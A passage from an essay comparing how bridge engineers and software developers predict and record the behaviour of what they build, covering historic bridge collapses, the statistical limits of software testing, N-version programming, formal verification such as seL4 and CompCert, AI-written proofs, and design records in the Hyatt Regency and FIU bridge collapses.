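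Continuity also has exceptions. If you stand a plastic ruler on end and press down on it, it stays almost straight until it suddenly bows sideways. This is called *buckling*, and it can happen to any slender part under compression. The compressed top of a beam can buckle too, twisting the whole beam sideways if nothing holds it in place. Engineers calculate the load at which this happens with formulas other than wL²/8. The beam calculation holds only if the load is steady, the beam can't twist and the steel stays below its yield strength.

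### From rules of thumb to automatic design

People built bridges for centuries before they could do this calculation. They used rules of thumb about proportions, and Shaw thinks the hardest part of getting beyond them was identifying the right basic concepts, such as force. Galileo analysed beams in 1638. He correctly found that strength grows with the square of the depth, but he assumed the stress was the same across the whole cross-section, so his formula gives beams three times the strength that the modern one does.

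In the late seventeenth century, Isaac Newton and Pierre Varignon worked out how forces combine. That was the basis of *statics*, which justifies the designer's imaginary cut. Calculating the stress inside the beam required the new mathematics of calculus and another theory, the *strength of materials*. Shaw credits this theory to Charles-Augustin de Coulomb and Claude-Louis Navier but dates it to the early eighteenth century, before either was born. Coulomb worked on beams in the 1770s and Navier in the 1820s. Designers also needed tables of the properties of real materials. Shaw dates the formal analysis of a bridge structure to around 1850 and a systematic theory to around 1950.

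Pennsylvania's bridge program, BRADD, automates much of this work. According to TR News' *Computer-Aided Bridge Design* (1991), BRADD-2 came into general use in March 1988, and the state's transport department had designed more than 160 bridges with it by June 1990. Preparing the contract plans for a simple bridge had taken 500 to 1,000 person-hours. With the program it took 80 to 100, including checks and changes to suit the site, though the plans occasionally needed modification. *Automation* (Rosick, Mlynarski and Fitzgerald, 2005) describes a later version that goes from the definition of the problem to the contract drawings for "typical single span bridges". A program can design typical bridges because engineers had already worked out how to design them and where the method stops applying.

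The department also limits what other companies' programs may be used for, in effect writing down a domain of validity for each. PennDOT's *Accepted Commercially Available or Consultant Developed Software* (2025) lists the versions that the department has tested, and the main bridge-analysis programs must be evaluated again after any change. Designers may use several general-purpose programs for basic analysis but not for earthquakes or moving traffic. They may not use some versions of one program, LUSAS, to analyse materials that behave non-linearly, as steel does once it yields. Designers remain responsible for the results even when they use an accepted program.

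### Two bridges that outgrew their theories

In the 1840s, foundries seldom cast iron beams longer than about 30 feet. To cross wider gaps, railway engineers joined several beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties as a precaution. The longest bridge of this type, spanning almost 100 feet, carried the Chester and Holyhead Railway over the River Dee. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who writes about failures, recounts in American Scientist (2004) that the bridge collapsed suddenly in 1847, just after workers had added gravel to its roadbed.

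Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* explains that the cast-iron beams had buckled by twisting sideways. A beam can buckle this way even if it has plenty of strength against bending downwards. On shorter spans the danger of buckling had been small enough to ignore. The ties added compression and bending to the beams, though designers thought they provided a reserve of strength.

The government's inspector of railways, an outsider, disliked this kind of ironwork but passed the bridge in 1846. He later virtually admitted that he did so because many others like it seemed to be standing up well. That would have been a fair reason to approve another short bridge. The official investigation cleared the engineer, Robert Stephenson. The historian James Sutherland, whom Petroski quotes, blames "group myopia" among the most distinguished engineers of the day, and the inspector had no better theory of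 these beams than they did.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, had much better mathematics behind it, but a wind of 42 miles an hour destroyed it in 1940. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was the leading advocate of deflection theory, which calculates how the cables and deck of a suspension bridge share a load as they move under it. He wanted a light, slender deck. The main span was more than half a mile long and 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, which had opened in 1931. Each foot of the deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds, compared with 31,000 for the older bridge.

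When a light deck starts to twist, the air flows around it differently, and the changed forces can twist it further. Suspension bridge designers of the time didn't include this effect in their calculations. The software developer Vanderburg, in *Bridges and Software*, concludes that deflection theory was deeply flawed, though he says he knows bridge history only as a layman. It would be fairer to say that the theory was good for steady loads, but designers relied on it for a deck so light that wind became the main danger. Investigators found that the design had followed the accepted practice of its day.

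Earlier engineers had understood the danger better. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied suspension bridges that wind had destroyed, and he stiffened his own with trusses and extra cables. These worked so well that later designers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left out the trusses and extra cables. There were also recent warnings, as the Golden Gate Bridge had rippled slightly in the wind and the Thousand Islands Bridge had swung enough to be at risk.

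### Stretching a successful design

In 1977, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker looked for a pattern in such failures. Brady reports that they examined 143 accidents and picked out the Dee Bridge, the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907), Tacoma Narrows and a group of steel box-girder bridges that failed around 1970. They concluded that the designers had made the bridges as strong as accepted methods required, but had unwittingly introduced a new kind of behaviour. A factor that mattered little in the early, smaller bridges had become decisive as the bridges grew. Meanwhile, the profession had forgotten the basis of its design methods and "their limits of validity".

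The beam formula shows how size alone can have this effect. Suppose the beam's own weight makes up 0.75 kN of its 20 kN per metre load and causes a stress of only about 6 MPa. A beam ten times larger in every dimension would weigh 100 times as much per metre and span ten times as far, so its own weight would cause 10,000 times the bending moment. Its section modulus would be only 1,000 times greater, so the stress from its own weight would be ten times higher, at more than 60 MPa. No engineer forgets about weight, but wind and twisting can also become more important as size increases, and a designer who has never had trouble from them may not think to calculate them.

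Box girders fit the pattern well. Firth, in *Learning from history*, describes them as a relatively new technology that many designers adopted in the 1960s. The Cleddau Bridge at Milford Haven in Wales collapsed during construction in 1970, killing four people, and the collapse of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne killed 35 a few months later. Slight errors in shape and stresses left over from welding had made the steel plates buckle.

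The Tay and Quebec bridges fit the pattern less well. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than engineers were used to. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what may have hit the bridge on the night it fell. A recent study suggests that metal fatigue also played a part. At Quebec, where 75 of the 86 workers on the bridge died, a royal commission criticised the disorganised way the project was run. The principal consulting engineer had never visited the site.

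Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart, perhaps because that is long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the last. They offered this only as a point for discussion, and it deserves no more weight. In the early 1990s, the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables running to towers, seemed the most likely type to fail around 2000. The cables did vibrate, by as much as 4 feet from side to side on one Chinese bridge, but engineers fitted dampers and the predicted disaster didn't happen. Petroski then argued that two swaying footbridges had continued the cycle. According to Brady, he left out the deadly collapse of a Minneapolis road bridge in 2007 because its cause was undersized steel plates, not a new kind of behaviour. The 30-year pattern is hard to refute if it can include a closed footbridge but leave out a fatal collapse.

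Still, the footbridges are good examples of designs that left out a load. London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000 because it swayed so much. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and the designers hadn't allowed for this. Once the bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris had swayed on its opening day the year before, even though 150 people had danced on it in a test meant to reveal such problems. The dancers evidently hadn't loaded it the way an ordinary crowd did.

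Sibly and Walker started with accidents, so their work can't show how often engineers stretch a design without it failing. The Swiss engineer Robert Maillart built new kinds of reinforced-concrete arch that the mathematical methods of his time couldn't analyse. In Vanderburg's account, he tested his ideas by rolling barrels full of concrete over replicas. One of his bridges fell after an avalanche buried it and another was replaced by a bigger one, but the rest are still in use. If that account is right, physical tests can sometimes make up for a missing theory, at least when the engineer knows the theory is missing.

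### How often bridges fall down

About one bridge in 8,500 collapses each year, according to the median observed rate in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023). The median probability of failure that engineers calculate is about one in 5,000. An earlier review, *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges* (Proske, 2019), also found good agreement between observed collapse rates and calculated probabilities.

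The figures differ by less than a factor of two, which looks impressive for such rare events but may be partly luck. The calculations largely concern individual ways a structure can fail, such as bending, while floods cause many of the actual collapses. The figures are also averages, so they wouldn't reveal a badly wrong prediction for one unusual bridge.

Proske finds that bridge collapses have become rarer over the centuries and in recent decades, citing American data for the recent decline. The records of one American state don't show the same improvement. About one bridge in 4,700 failed there each year over a 25-year period, and bridges from newer eras were not clearly less likely to fail.

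The causes of collapse have changed more clearly. In figures that Proske cites, lack of knowledge accounted for more than half of bridge collapses before 1900 and accounts for almost none today. *Bridge collapses in Italy across the 21st century* (D'Angelo, Civera and colleagues, 2025) lists 246 collapses between 2000 and 2023, with 70 deaths. It attributes 80.5 percent to water and classes 16.3 percent of all the collapses as human-caused. Italy has no complete register of its bridges, which made it impossible to calculate a reliable failure rate. *Dataset of Bridge Collapses in Italy Spanning more than 25 years (2000–2025)* (Paolini, Civera and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to 250, using archives, news reports and satellite images. These sources could easily miss the collapse of a small bridge on a country road.

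The label "natural" somewhat understates engineers' responsibility, because someone decides how large a flood a bridge should withstand and how deep its foundations should go. Proske thinks that for floods these early decisions matter more than maintenance.

The figure of one in 8,500 can't be compared directly with a failure rate for software, because the two would measure different things. A bridge is a single object, and people usually notice if it collapses. With software, one could count products, installed copies or hours of use, and the same mistake may be present in a million copies. Software failures also include less severe events. The Millennium Bridge's closure doesn't count as a collapse, but most people would say that a program had failed if its owner withdrew it after three days. The causes differ as well, since a flood can destroy a sound bridge, and that has no close equivalent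 when a payroll program miscalculates overtime.

Bridge statistics also provide little evidence about whether better calculations would have saved the bridges that fell. *Failed Bridges* (The Happy Pontist, 2010), a blogger's discussion of a book by the engineer Joachim Scheer, quotes Scheer as finding "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". Some failures came from gross recklessness, and some from design changes that nobody checked. Others came from possibilities that nobody had included in the calculation. The Dee Bridge, for example, failed by twisting, which a more precise value for the bending stress would not have prevented.

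The claim that engineers predict behaviour from models whose limits they know is therefore sound for the 10-metre beam and for the ordinary bridges that BRADD designs. It is weaker for a bridge much longer, lighter or more slender than its predecessors, because its designers may know the theory well and still not know where it stops working. Moisseiff, for example, was less worried about the wind than Roebling had been, although he could calculate more about a suspension bridge.

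## Whether a program's behaviour can be predicted: testing and proof

The designer of the 10-metre beam could rely on continuity, so a successful test with one load also covered lighter loads of the same kind. Software developers can't rely on continuity, as David Parnas argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had just resigned from a panel advising the American government on computers for a planned shield against nuclear missiles, because he thought nobody could make the shield's software trustworthy.

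According to Parnas, engineers have two ways to rule out surprises. If small changes in a system's input always cause small changes in its output, they can analyse it with the mathematics of continuous functions and then test that its parts stay within their normal range. If the system has only a few possible states, like a simple set of railway signals, they can test them all. Computer chips have far too many states for that, but they consist largely of copies of a few small circuits, and the makers can test each kind completely. A large program has even more states and hardly any repetition, so neither method works. Parnas thought that better technology would never remove this difference.

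### A changed character and an extra quarter of an hour

The part of the payroll program that handles overtime might look like this:

```
if hours > 40:
    pay = 40 * rate + (hours - 40) * rate * 1.5
else:
    pay = hours * rate
```

For someone who works 45 hours at £20, the program correctly pays £950. If the programmer types `<` instead of `>`, the program applies each rule to the wrong hours. The same person now gets £900, with no overtime. Someone who works 30 hours gets £500 instead of £600, because the program subtracts ten hours at the overtime rate. Someone who works exactly 40 hours gets £800 from either version, so a tester who tried only that case would miss the mistake.

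A small change in the input can be just as damaging. Suppose the program stores the week's hours as a number of quarter-hours in a single byte, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. An employee who works 63¾ hours, or 255 quarter-hours, gets £1,512.50, and every test up to that number of hours would pass. If the employee works 64 hours, the count should be 256, but that doesn't fit, so it goes back to 0 and the employee gets nothing.

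This also means that software has no equivalent of a safety factor. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that software fails because of particular, unobvious combinations of events, not because something a designer could have measured is too large. A bridge designer who is unsure about the traffic can specify a deeper beam, but nobody can make a payroll program twice as strong as it needs to be. Littlewood and Strigini add that building the same functions in hardware usually wouldn't help, because complexity causes the problem.

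Parnas slightly overstates the contrast. A bridge's behaviour can also change suddenly, as when a part buckles, and the overtime rule itself is continuous, since an extra minute of work should always earn slightly more. A tester who can read the code will also know to try 39, 40 and 41 hours. But a successful test at 50 hours supports a conclusion about 51 only if the tester knows that the code treats them alike, whereas physics provides that kind of knowledge for the beam.

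### How far testing reaches

A tester who knows nothing about the code can still use statistics to estimate how often a program might fail. Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, and testers run it for T hours under realistic conditions. The probability that it never fails in that time is e^(−λT), which is about 5 percent when λT equals 3. A program with a failure rate above 3/T therefore has less than a 5 percent chance of finishing the test without failing. If no failures occur, statisticians call 3/T the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

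| Hours of testing without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (about six weeks) | One failure in 333 hours |
| 8,766 (one year) | One failure in about 2,900 hours |
| 1 million (114 years) | One failure in 333,000 hours |
| 3 billion (about 340,000 years) | One failure in a billion hours |

The last row matters in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software wherever engineers quantify the other risks.

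*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating how long testers would have to wait for a failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten.

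Testing takes less time for programs that run rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing for the same reliability would take about 16 days. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second, so at that testing speed, testing its inputs would take at least as long as the program takes to handle them in flight.

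Littlewood and Strigini also conclude that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run without failing, should give it an even chance of running for as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, and an even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours without failure first. Anyone who wants more confidence than this must have had good reasons for it before the test began.

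The 3/T bound, too, holds only if the test inputs resemble those in actual use, somebody recognises wrong answers, and the program stays the same. If a programmer corrects a fault during testing, the correction may introduce another, so strictly T must be counted again from zero. Statistical tests of AI systems depend on the same three conditions.

Correcting faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures usually show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the test records of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time to its next failure, and by the 130th, the ratio had risen to 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

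*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, even though the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Writing the program several times

Engineers often protect a machine against a faulty part by fitting three copies and using the result that most of them agree on. The software equivalent is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares their outputs. Butler and Finelli show why this is attractive. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could then establish an extremely low failure rate without waiting for a joint failure.

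John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later chaired the task force that rejected licensing, tested whether programs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, separately write programs from the same specification. The programs used simulated radar echoes to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

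Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Some students had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one had checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting 180 degrees. Other faults appeared in only one program, including a `y[i]` that should have been `y[j]`. That wrong letter caused 1,297 failures in the million tests. A fault that rare has about a 77 percent chance of causing no failures in 200 tests.

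Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their developers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program gets an input wrong, the input is probably difficult, so the next program is more likely to get it wrong too.

The experiment has limits. The programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little work experience, although the most experienced one's program shared several faults with the others. Knight and Leveson also counted a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, though only one was the launch decision. They concluded that calculations that assume versions fail independently overstate their combined reliability, but did not claim that using several versions is useless. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that several versions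 are somewhat more reliable than one.

Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program, but AI systems have made this cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Programs written by a single AI system might well share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did, so anyone who relies on a vote among their outputs should first repeat Knight and Leveson's test on them.

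### Proving something about a small function

Logic offers a way to cover all inputs without running the program on any of them. Suppose that some employees are entitled to the better of two amounts, one calculated with weekly overtime and the other with daily overtime. This function chooses between them:

```
higher(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    else: return b
```

Under the specification, the result must be at least as large as a, at least as large as b, and equal to one of them. The programmer can choose any method that meets these conditions. The third condition is easy to forget, but without it a function that returned a + b would meet the specification, and the firm would pay the employee both amounts.

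The proof also assumes that a and b are non-negative whole numbers of pence, and that the computer does what the programming language's rules require.

The proof then has two cases. If a is greater than b, the function returns a, which is at least as large as a, at least as large as b, and equal to a. If a is not greater than b, then b is at least as large as a. The function returns b, which also meets all three conditions. There is no other case, so the function meets its specification for every pair of amounts. If each amount takes up 64 bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs, and nobody could test them all.

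If the programmer types `<` instead of `>`, the proof fails in its first case. The function now returns a when a is the smaller amount, but the result must be at least as large as b. A test with two equal amounts would pass despite the error.

The proof also depends on the assumption about whole numbers. Many languages have a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and a test of whether any amount is greater than it is always false. If b has that value, the function returns it, and the employee has no usable wage. The proof is still sound, but it doesn't cover this input.

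To make this a formal proof, somebody writes the steps in a language precise enough for a computer to read. A program called a *proof checker* then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The checker can be small because it only has to recognise valid steps, not find them. The proof's author doesn't have to be careful or honest, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

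### A kernel and a compiler

By 1985, Parnas had seen proofs only of programs well under 500 lines long. The best-known proof since then is of seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. The microkernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described a formal proof that the kernel's C code meets a specification of everything the kernel should do.

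They worked through three layers. The top layer is an abstract specification, which describes the effect of each request to the kernel. The middle layer is a more detailed specification that adds the data structures and methods, and the bottom layer is the C code. They proved that each lower layer does only what the layer above it allows. About 80 percent of the properties they proved concerned *invariants*, facts that must remain true while the kernel works. For example, every link in a list of waiting tasks might have to point to the right place. The proof has to show that no other part of the kernel can break the list, so a single invariant can involve thousands of lines of code.

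Klein and colleagues write that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". Shaw counts this kind of prediction as a mark of engineering, and a bridge designer can seldom claim as much. Unlike the beam calculation, the kernel proof needs no margin for error within its assumptions.

The proof took a lot of work. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 lines of C. The whole project, including the design, research and new tools, took about 25 person-years. That is about 300 proved lines of C per person-year, though a second project could presumably go faster.

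The kernel's designers also made it easier to prove correct. They kept device drivers and decisions about allocating memory outside the kernel, and mostly prevented other events from interrupting it. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is feasible only if designers plan for it. If so, people can't simply add proofs afterwards to the large programs they already depend on.

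The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which its results depend. The hardware must work, and no device may overwrite the kernel's memory on its own. About 340 lines of code written directly in one processor's instructions must be correct, as must the roughly 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The results originally also depended on a correct compiler, but *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, extended the proof to the instructions the processor runs. The proof that secrets don't leak excludes timing, as when a program infers something from how long another takes.

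This list serves the same purpose as Pennsylvania's list of what bridge designers may calculate with each program. It is unusually complete, because a checker rejects any step that depends on an unstated assumption. Moisseiff had no checker to help him notice what his theory of suspension bridges left out.

Outsiders have tested another proved program, the C compiler CompCert. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and looked for programs that behaved differently depending on which compiler was used. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

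Csmith found errors in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not then cover. But in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, it found none of the bugs it had found in every other compiler tested. About six years of computer time turned up no mistranslations by the version under development in early 2011. This is good evidence for proof, because the people looking for bugs had not written CompCert themselves.

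Ordinary compilers have improved as well. In July 2019, John Regehr, one of Csmith's makers, ran a million of its tests overnight on LLVM, a widely used compiler, and found no failures. LLVM may still have bugs, because Csmith's programs have a limited style and years of testing may leave only bugs that such programs rarely or never trigger. The 3/T bound has the same weakness, since it applies only to inputs like the ones in the test.

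### Cheaper proofs and their gaps

Amazon's engineers use a method that takes less work, which Newcombe and colleagues describe in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). The engineers write a design in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how a system may change from one moment to the next. A tool then explores every possible sequence of events in a small version of the design, perhaps with only a few computers. In DynamoDB, a database spread over many computers, the tool found a fault that could lose customers' data. The shortest sequence of events that triggered the fault had 35 steps, so ordinary testing would have been unlikely to find it.

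New users got useful results after two or three weeks of learning. But the tool checks the design, not the code, so programmers can still introduce mistakes when they implement the design. The tool may also miss a fault that appears only in larger versions.

Even proofs about the code don't rule out every bug. Fonseca and colleagues' *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved that groups of computers would coordinate correctly. It found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give customers wrong results.

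None of the bugs was in the coordination methods that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in unproved code that connected the systems to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. The proofs had therefore worked where they applied, and the bug hunters could use them to decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test the proofs' assumptions, and it could find 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

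### Three objections to proving programs correct

Computer scientists were objecting to program proofs long before these systems existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result elsewhere, which exposes mistakes, rather than because it has a proof on paper. They thought nobody would do that for a long, tedious proof about a payroll program. Parnas similarly complained that proofs are unreliable when they are long, complex and read only by their author.

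Proof checkers overcome much of this objection, because nobody needs to read a 200,000-line proof if a small program has checked every step. The seL4 project advises, "If you are worried about the proof, be worried about the assumptions". *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's blog forty years after the original paper, quoted the good results for CompCert. But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis are still right about specifications. No checker can establish whether a specification describes the right behaviour, so people have to read it, argue about it and try it out.

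The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that program verification rested on a confusion between algorithms and programs running on physical machines. People can prove things about algorithms, he wrote, because algorithms are abstract, but a physical machine can always behave differently from its description. His article provoked angry letters from computer scientists, some of whom thought he was attacking a claim that nobody made.

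Fetzer's point is correct, and the seL4 project makes a similar one about faulty hardware and cosmic rays. It applies equally to bridges, since the beam formula describes an ideal beam and someone still has to check the steel. The more important difference, which Littlewood and Strigini identify, is that bridge designers can cover a mismatch between theory and reality with a safety margin, while the designers of a proved program have no general way to do so. If one assumption is false, the proof puts no limit on how badly the program may behave.

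Brian Cantwell Smith, also a philosopher, was more worried about the specification. *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that a proof compares a program with a description of the world but cannot show that the description is adequate. A program that treated every large radar echo as a threat could have met its specification.

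In the terms used here, Smith is saying that verification isn't validation, and nobody has a good reply that removes the problem. The seL4 project also accepts that users may expect things of the kernel that its proofs don't cover. But this is hardly an argument against proof, just as the steps on the town's footbridge were no reason to stop calculating the strength of beams.

### When AI systems write the proofs

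AI systems can now do some of the work of writing proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether AI systems could write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The success rate was 82 percent in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the reasoning automatically. It was 44 percent in Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, which requires more of the steps to be spelled out. On Dafny tasks where only the proof was missing, the best rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. AI systems have improved considerably since then, so today's success rates are probably higher.

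Most of these tasks were tiny compared with seL4. Still, AI systems are well suited to this work. Ordinary code written by an AI system may only look right, but an AI system writing a formal proof can keep trying until the checker accepts one. People then have to trust the checker, but they can ignore how the AI system found the proof.

The specification is harder to automate. *Verina* (Ye et al., 2025) tested AI systems on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. On a single attempt, the best system got only about half the specifications right. It succeeded on fewer than one in twenty proofs, but a checker rejects bad proofs, while it can't detect a bad specification. An AI system given the careless version of the wage function's specification could return a + b, along with a valid proof that this meets the specification.

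Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expects AI to make formal proof common and the main challenge to become writing specifications. That seems right, but Smith and Parnas had already identified this difficulty in 1985, when proofs took so much work that few projects got far enough for it to matter. If proofs become easy, they will save real work, but more people will find that they have proved their program meets the wrong specification.

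### What programmers could predict and what they do

A program can therefore have a better predictive model than a bridge. The proof of seL4 covers every input and needs no allowance for uneven steel, and its assumptions fit on a single web page. Outside those assumptions, the program's model is worse than the bridge's, because the program's designer has no safety margin.

Most software has no such proof. Parnas wrote in 1985 that companies release a program when new errors turn up too slowly to worry management, rather than when they know it is correct. Automated tests have made that process much faster, but they still check only a sample of a program's behaviour. That is often reasonable, since preventing the occasional lost order on the candle shop's website wouldn't justify spending a year proving 300 lines of code.

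The complaint that software developers often can't predict what their programs will do thus fairly describes practice. But developers can make a small program whose behaviour they can predict exactly, if they decide to do so before designing it and somebody pays for the work.

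## What a design record is for, and what software teams write down

A designer who has correctly predicted how a beam will behave still has to leave a design record for people who weren't involved in the design. The record for the 10-metre beam should include the reason for anything whose purpose isn't obvious, such as the braces that keep the beam from twisting.

A record like this has three uses. Before construction, a second engineer can repeat the calculation and question its assumptions. Later, anyone who wants to change the bridge can check what the change will affect. If the town decides to hang a water main weighing 3 kN per metre from the beam, an engineer can work out in minutes that the bending moment will rise from 250 to 287.5 kNm and the safety factor will fall from 2.13 to 1.85. Without the record, someone would first have to measure the beam and test a piece of its steel.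 If the bridge falls down, investigators can compare what the designer assumed with what they find in the wreckage.

A design record should let a competent stranger work out why the designer made a choice and what would break if somebody changed it. Structural engineers' records sometimes fail to do this too, despite their drawings, stamps and reviewers.

### One rod or two

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri. The hotel had been open for about a year. The National Bureau of Standards' official report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), lists 113 dead and 186 injured, while the Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* lists 114 dead and more than 200 injured.

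The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and both hung from the roof on steel rods. Hollow steel beams ran across the underside of each walkway. In the original drawings, each rod ran from the roof through a fourth-floor beam and then a second-floor beam, with a nut and washer under each beam to hold it up.

In early 1979 the steel fabricator drew two shorter rods in place of each long one. The first ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The second started four inches farther in on the same beam and ran down to the second floor.

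If two people hang from a rope, one above the other, each holds up only their own weight. If the lower person lets go of the rope and grabs the upper one's ankles, the upper person's hands have to hold both of them. In the same way, using two rods passed the lower walkway's weight into the fourth-floor beam before it reached the upper rod, which doubled the load on the nut under that beam. The total load hanging from the roof stayed the same, so anyone who checked only the total would have missed the change.

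The building code also required a safety margin. According to the investigators, a connection that met the code should have been able to bear at least 1.67 times its design load.

| Fourth-floor connection | One long rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Strength expected under the code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Average strength estimated from tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
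| Share of the expected strength | 60 percent | 27 percent |

The original version was already too weak to meet the building code, though it would have held that evening. The version the builders put up could barely support its own weight, which put about 84 kN on the most heavily loaded connection. That connection could probably bear about 81 kN. The people on the walkways, at most about 63 of them, added another 11 kN. Once any one of the six connections failed, the others couldn't carry its load.

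The structural engineer should have recalculated the connection before approving the fabricator's drawings, because the engineer's firm had agreed to provide all the structural engineering for the hotel and the change altered the path of the load. The fabricator proposed the change and should have pointed out its effect. But American engineers often leave the details of connections to fabricators, so each side can easily assume that the other has done the calculation. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the drawings, but the stamps didn't show what each of them had checked.

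The investigators asked for the original design calculations and any orders changing the walkways' structure, but the mayor's office couldn't obtain them. Someone may have done the calculations, but without the records, the National Bureau of Standards had to weigh pieces of the wreckage, build copies of the connections and break them in a laboratory. The steel designers' manual did not include this type of connection among its suggested details. The investigators wrote that without tests or a validated predictive model, nobody could be reasonably certain how much load it would hold.

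A second change lacked a clear record. On 4 April 1978, five days after the date on the structural drawings, the architects and city officials agreed to encase the walkways' steel in gypsum board to protect it from fire. The board made up about 13 percent of the weight of a typical span. Investigators couldn't tell whether anyone had altered the structure to allow for the added weight.

A note beside the original detail could have said that each nut carried one floor and that the rod carried both. A stranger who read it would have had a good chance of seeing how the second rod changed the loads. The drawings alone were accurate enough for the builders, who followed them.

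### A bridge with calculations and a reviewer

The footbridge at Florida International University in Miami had far better records. It was still under construction on 15 March 2018, when its main span fell on a busy road and killed six people. The span was about 174 feet long and weighed about 930 tons, according to *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019) by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The main official report is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign blame.

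The bridge was a concrete truss, with a single row of sloping and upright members joining the deck to a canopy above. The NTSB found no other design like it. The collapse began at the north end, where a sloping member met the deck at about 32 degrees. At that angle, the member pushed along the deck about 1.6 times as hard as it pressed down. Friction and steel bars had to keep the member from sliding off the end.

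The designers, FIGG Bridge Engineers, made two errors in calculating this joint. They designed it for a sliding force of less than 4,450 kN, but after the collapse, four Federal Highway Administration staff members each modeled the bridge in different software, and all four got about 8,100 kN. FIGG also overestimated the joint's resistance by about 20 percent. Designers normally multiply a bridge's weight by 1.25 to be cautious. But here the weight pressed the two surfaces together and helped them grip, so multiplying it made the joint look stronger than it was.

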